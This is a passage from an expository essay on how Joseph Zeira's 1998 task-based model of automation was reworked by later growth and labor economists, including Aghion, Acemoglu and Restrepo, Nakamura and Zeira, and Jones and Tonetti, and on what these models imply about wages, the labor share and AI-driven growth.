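| One-half | 50% | 2% |
| Three-quarters | 25% | 4% |
| Nine-tenths | 10% | 10% |

In Zeira's comparison of two countries, the factor 1/(1 − α) turned a small productivity gap into a larger wage gap. Aghion and colleagues apply the same factor to a single economy over time. As α approaches 1, growth rises without limit, which connects the model to the old speculation that AI could make growth explode.

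### What the restatement leaves out

Aghion and colleagues keep Zeira's idea that capital replaces labor task by task, but drop most of what he used it for. They do not compare countries, and their model has no productivity threshold below which a country fails to mechanize. Every task needs the same amount of capital, and α rises for reasons outside the model instead of in response to wages. They also assume that the adoption condition holds, mentioning in a footnote to their next model that firms will use capital in the tasks they could automate only if a "technical condition" is met.

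The adoption condition matters a good deal when capital is scarce. With A set to 1 in the longer equation for output, raising α from one-third to one-half increases output per worker from 3 to 4 in an economy with 4 units of capital per worker. In an economy with half a unit of capital per worker, the same change lowers output per worker from 1.5 to about 1.4, because the capital is spread across too many tasks. Firms there would stop automating at one-third, where a unit of capital costs as much as a worker. The equations therefore still produce Zeira's result about poor countries, but only if the reader restores the adoption condition.

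Aghion and colleagues also call the Xᵢ "tasks" instead of "intermediate goods", and say that they "follow Acemoglu and Autor (2011)" in this. Economists who learned Zeira's model in this form saw it described in the language of labor economics, so it looked more like part of that field's task approach than it had in 1998.

### The trouble with the labor share

In Zeira's model, if firms keep automating, α approaches 1, so growth accelerates and the labor share falls to zero. Firms automated a great deal in the twentieth century, but neither happened. The economist Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1961 that growth rates and capital's share of income are fairly stable over long periods, which describes the United States well for most of the century. Aghion and colleagues concluded that Zeira's framework "needs to be improved".

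Nakamura and Zeira concede the point about the labor share and add that the 1998 model has a second shortcoming. It implies a Solow residual of zero. The Solow residual is the part of growth that added capital and labor do not explain, and economists usually find that it is positive. In Zeira's model, growth comes from capital taking over tasks. A firm that switches to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same saves nothing, so output rises only because there is more capital. If the machine were already cheaper than the worker when it became available, there would be some residual, but it would be small if the saving were small.

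The restatement avoids this second problem because A grows by itself. But then automation only magnifies growth that comes from somewhere else. If g is zero, the formula gives zero long-run growth for any fixed α below 1.

### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues responded to the labor-share problem by making tasks harder to substitute for one another. In their second model, a task that becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, which can't happen with Cobb-Douglas production. They call the tasks that people still do "weak links" because the economy needs them and they limit what the other tasks can contribute.

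The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who noted in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, for example, machines made food much cheaper, and agriculture's share of GDP fell.

In this model, the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share is

(β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ

Here β is the share of tasks that firms have automated, and ρ is a negative number that is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If ρ were zero, the ratio would be β/(1 − β), as in the restatement of Zeira's model.

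Suppose ρ is −1, there are 2 units of capital per worker, and machines do half of the tasks. Capital then receives one-third of income. If machines' share of the tasks rises to two-thirds while capital per worker stays the same, capital's share of income doubles to two-thirds. But if capital per worker also rises from 2 units to 8, capital's share of income stays at one-third, because the work that machines do has become much cheaper.

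Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Machines end up doing nearly all tasks, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of income. Automation can sustain growth in this model even if A stays constant. When ρ is −1, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year leads to long-run growth of 2 percent a year.

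These results hold only if automation and capital accumulation stay in balance. Aghion and colleagues admitted that either could outweigh the other, depending on assumptions about which they had no "strong priors". They showed only that it is possible for the labor share to survive almost complete automation.

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later proposed a more specific reason for the balance in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2022). They cite Zeira for the idea that machines take over tasks, and they also let machines improve at tasks they already do. Capital's share of income is β/Z, where β is the share of tasks that are automated and Z measures how productive the machines are. If β rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while Z rises from 1.2 to 1.5, capital's share stays at one-third. In their model, the labor share could have fallen in recent decades because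 automation sped up or because existing machines improved more slowly.

### New tasks and Zeira's own revision

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the published version of their 2016 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo offer new tasks as the remedy. They point out that Keynes correctly predicted rising incomes in the twentieth century but wrongly expected widespread technological unemployment, and new tasks help explain why it didn't happen. Suppose machines do 40 of 100 equally important tasks. If firms automate 6 more while inventors create 15 new ones for people, machines do 46 of 115 tasks, which is still 40 percent. In the restatement, α would stay the same, and so would the labor share and the growth rate.

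Nakamura and Zeira also add new tasks, but they need tasks to be fairly easy to substitute for one another, the opposite of what Aghion and colleagues assume. A firm will take up an additional task only if a greater variety of tasks raises output. If tasks are hard to substitute, a new one is another possible bottleneck.

Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem by having each new task replace an old one, so the total stays the same. Nakamura and Zeira doubt that tasks disappear in this way. They point out that people still grow wheat, olives and figs, and still need transport, although machines have replaced the animals.

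The two best-known remedies are therefore hard to combine in one simple model. Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, and they leave out new tasks partly for this reason. They treat a new technology as a new way of doing an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by GPS.

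Zeira considerably revised his 1998 account of growth in a model with Nakamura, which the *Journal of Economic Growth* published in 2024. In the new model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of tasks done by people increases. Automation affects how income is divided but not the long-run growth rate. The Solow residual becomes positive, and in the long run it equals the labor share times the growth rate of output per worker. With a labor share of two-thirds and growth of 1.8 percent, the average for US output per person since 1870, the residual would be 1.2 percent.

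Their main result is that unemployment caused by automation eventually disappears. Firms automate only if wages are high enough, and wages stay high enough only if the number of tasks people do grows faster than the number machines do. Each round of automation then displaces a smaller fraction of workers. If people do 100 tasks and firms automate 5 of them in a year, 5 percent of workers lose their jobs. If people later do 1,000 tasks and firms automate 10, only 1 percent lose their jobs.

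The revision is less convincing on the labor share. In Nakamura and Zeira's equations, the share depends on how many tasks machines do and what the machines cost, but not on how many new tasks there are. They keep the share above zero by assuming that the cost of machines rises steeply enough from one task to the next. They acknowledge that this is "actually an assumption on the future", but defend it by citing the historical stability of the labor share. Someone who expects AI to make machines cheap for almost every task would have no reason to accept the assumption.

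### How later authors credit Zeira

The credit given to Zeira varies a lot, even among papers that share authors. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo say that their framework builds on two of their own earlier papers, as well as the 2011 chapter by Acemoglu and Autor, the 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane, and Zeira's 1998 paper. The list runs from newest to oldest, so Zeira's place at the end is not a ranking, and it doesn't show what each paper contributed.

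In a 2023 review, Restrepo wrote that the idea of modeling the substitution of capital for labor task by task "is from Autor et al. (2003)". Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) divide the credit differently in their chapter *Tasks at work*. They write that "the microfoundations of the task model" (the individual production decisions that lie behind an economy-wide model) "go back to Zeira (1998)", and they describe the 2003 paper as the first "to use the task framework for systematically analyzing inequality".

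The 2025 wording fits the dates better because it separates the model from its use in labor economics. Its starting date is still too late if Nakamura and Zeira are right that Champernowne built the first such model in 1961.

Restrepo did not use that wording everywhere. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Restrepo (2025) cites Autor, Levy and Murnane; Acemoglu and Autor; and Acemoglu and Restrepo for task models, and does not include Zeira in the reference list. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the task-based model of automation's effects on the labor market as "pioneered by Autor et al."

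Growth economists tend to name Zeira first. Jones and Tonetti describe a literature on "task-based models of economic growth begun by Zeira (1998)", together with later work by Acemoglu and Restrepo and by Hémous and Olsen. Authors seem to choose a founder mostly according to whether they are writing about growth or the labor market, although Restrepo's AGI chapter covers both.

### Which recent papers use the model?

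Recent papers on AI and growth mostly use descendants of Zeira's model instead of the Cobb-Douglas version that bears his name. Jones and Tonetti's is among the closest in one respect, because firms choose between machines and workers by comparing costs. They use capital for a task only if

r/ψₖ ≤ w/ψₗ

where r is the cost of capital, w is the wage, and ψₖ and ψₗ are the amounts of the task that a unit of capital and a unit of labor can do. This is Zeira's adoption condition, which the 2017 restatement had reduced to a footnote.

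Jones and Tonetti used the model to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. A firm gains nothing when it switches to a machine that costs the same as a worker, but it gains afterward as the machine improves. Automation therefore plays a large role in productivity growth, unlike in Zeira's 1998 model. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth in the US private business sector up to 2023 would not have happened.

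The estimate depends on knowing which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti obtained this information by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary.

Their projections show how much depends on the weak links. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last tasks people do. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same argument about research, where people still have to decide which matrix to invert even though computers can invert it almost instantly.

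*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar model to study whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off an ever faster cycle of improvement. The paper describes its mechanics as almost identical to those of Aghion and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti, with computing power in the role of capital. An increase in effective computing power speeds up research, which increases effective computing power further. The paper is therefore linked to Zeira's model through the 2017 paper by Aghion and colleagues.

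Edhan and Hellman (2026) cite Zeira in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* but do not use his model. They mention his "early work" on machines replacing labor, then turn to "task-based models" that make the division of work between people and machines explicit. The distinction is doubtful because the adoption condition in Zeira's model determines that division.

Their production function has three inputs: capital, human labor and "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be owned and accumulated by investors. They ask when automation can finance itself without workers' savings. Suppose that continuing to automate requires an investment of 20 a year, and that the owners of machines save 30 percent of their income. If the owners earn 50, they save 15 and workers must supply the other 5. Once the owners earn 70, they save 21 and no longer need the workers'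 money. This account leaves out Zeira's feedback between wages and machines, and automation in it can continue to finance itself even if wages fall.

Restrepo's 2025 chapter comes closest to the outcome economists had objected to in Zeira's model. He assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. No firm will then pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. This is Zeira's adoption condition, although the chapter does not cite him. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $20 of computing power to replicate, the accountant can't earn more than $20 an hour.

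Wages therefore stop growing with output, and the labor share goes to zero. Restrepo derives this as a forecast for an economy with AGI, so the stable labor share of the twentieth century is not evidence against it. He also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI, provided computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.
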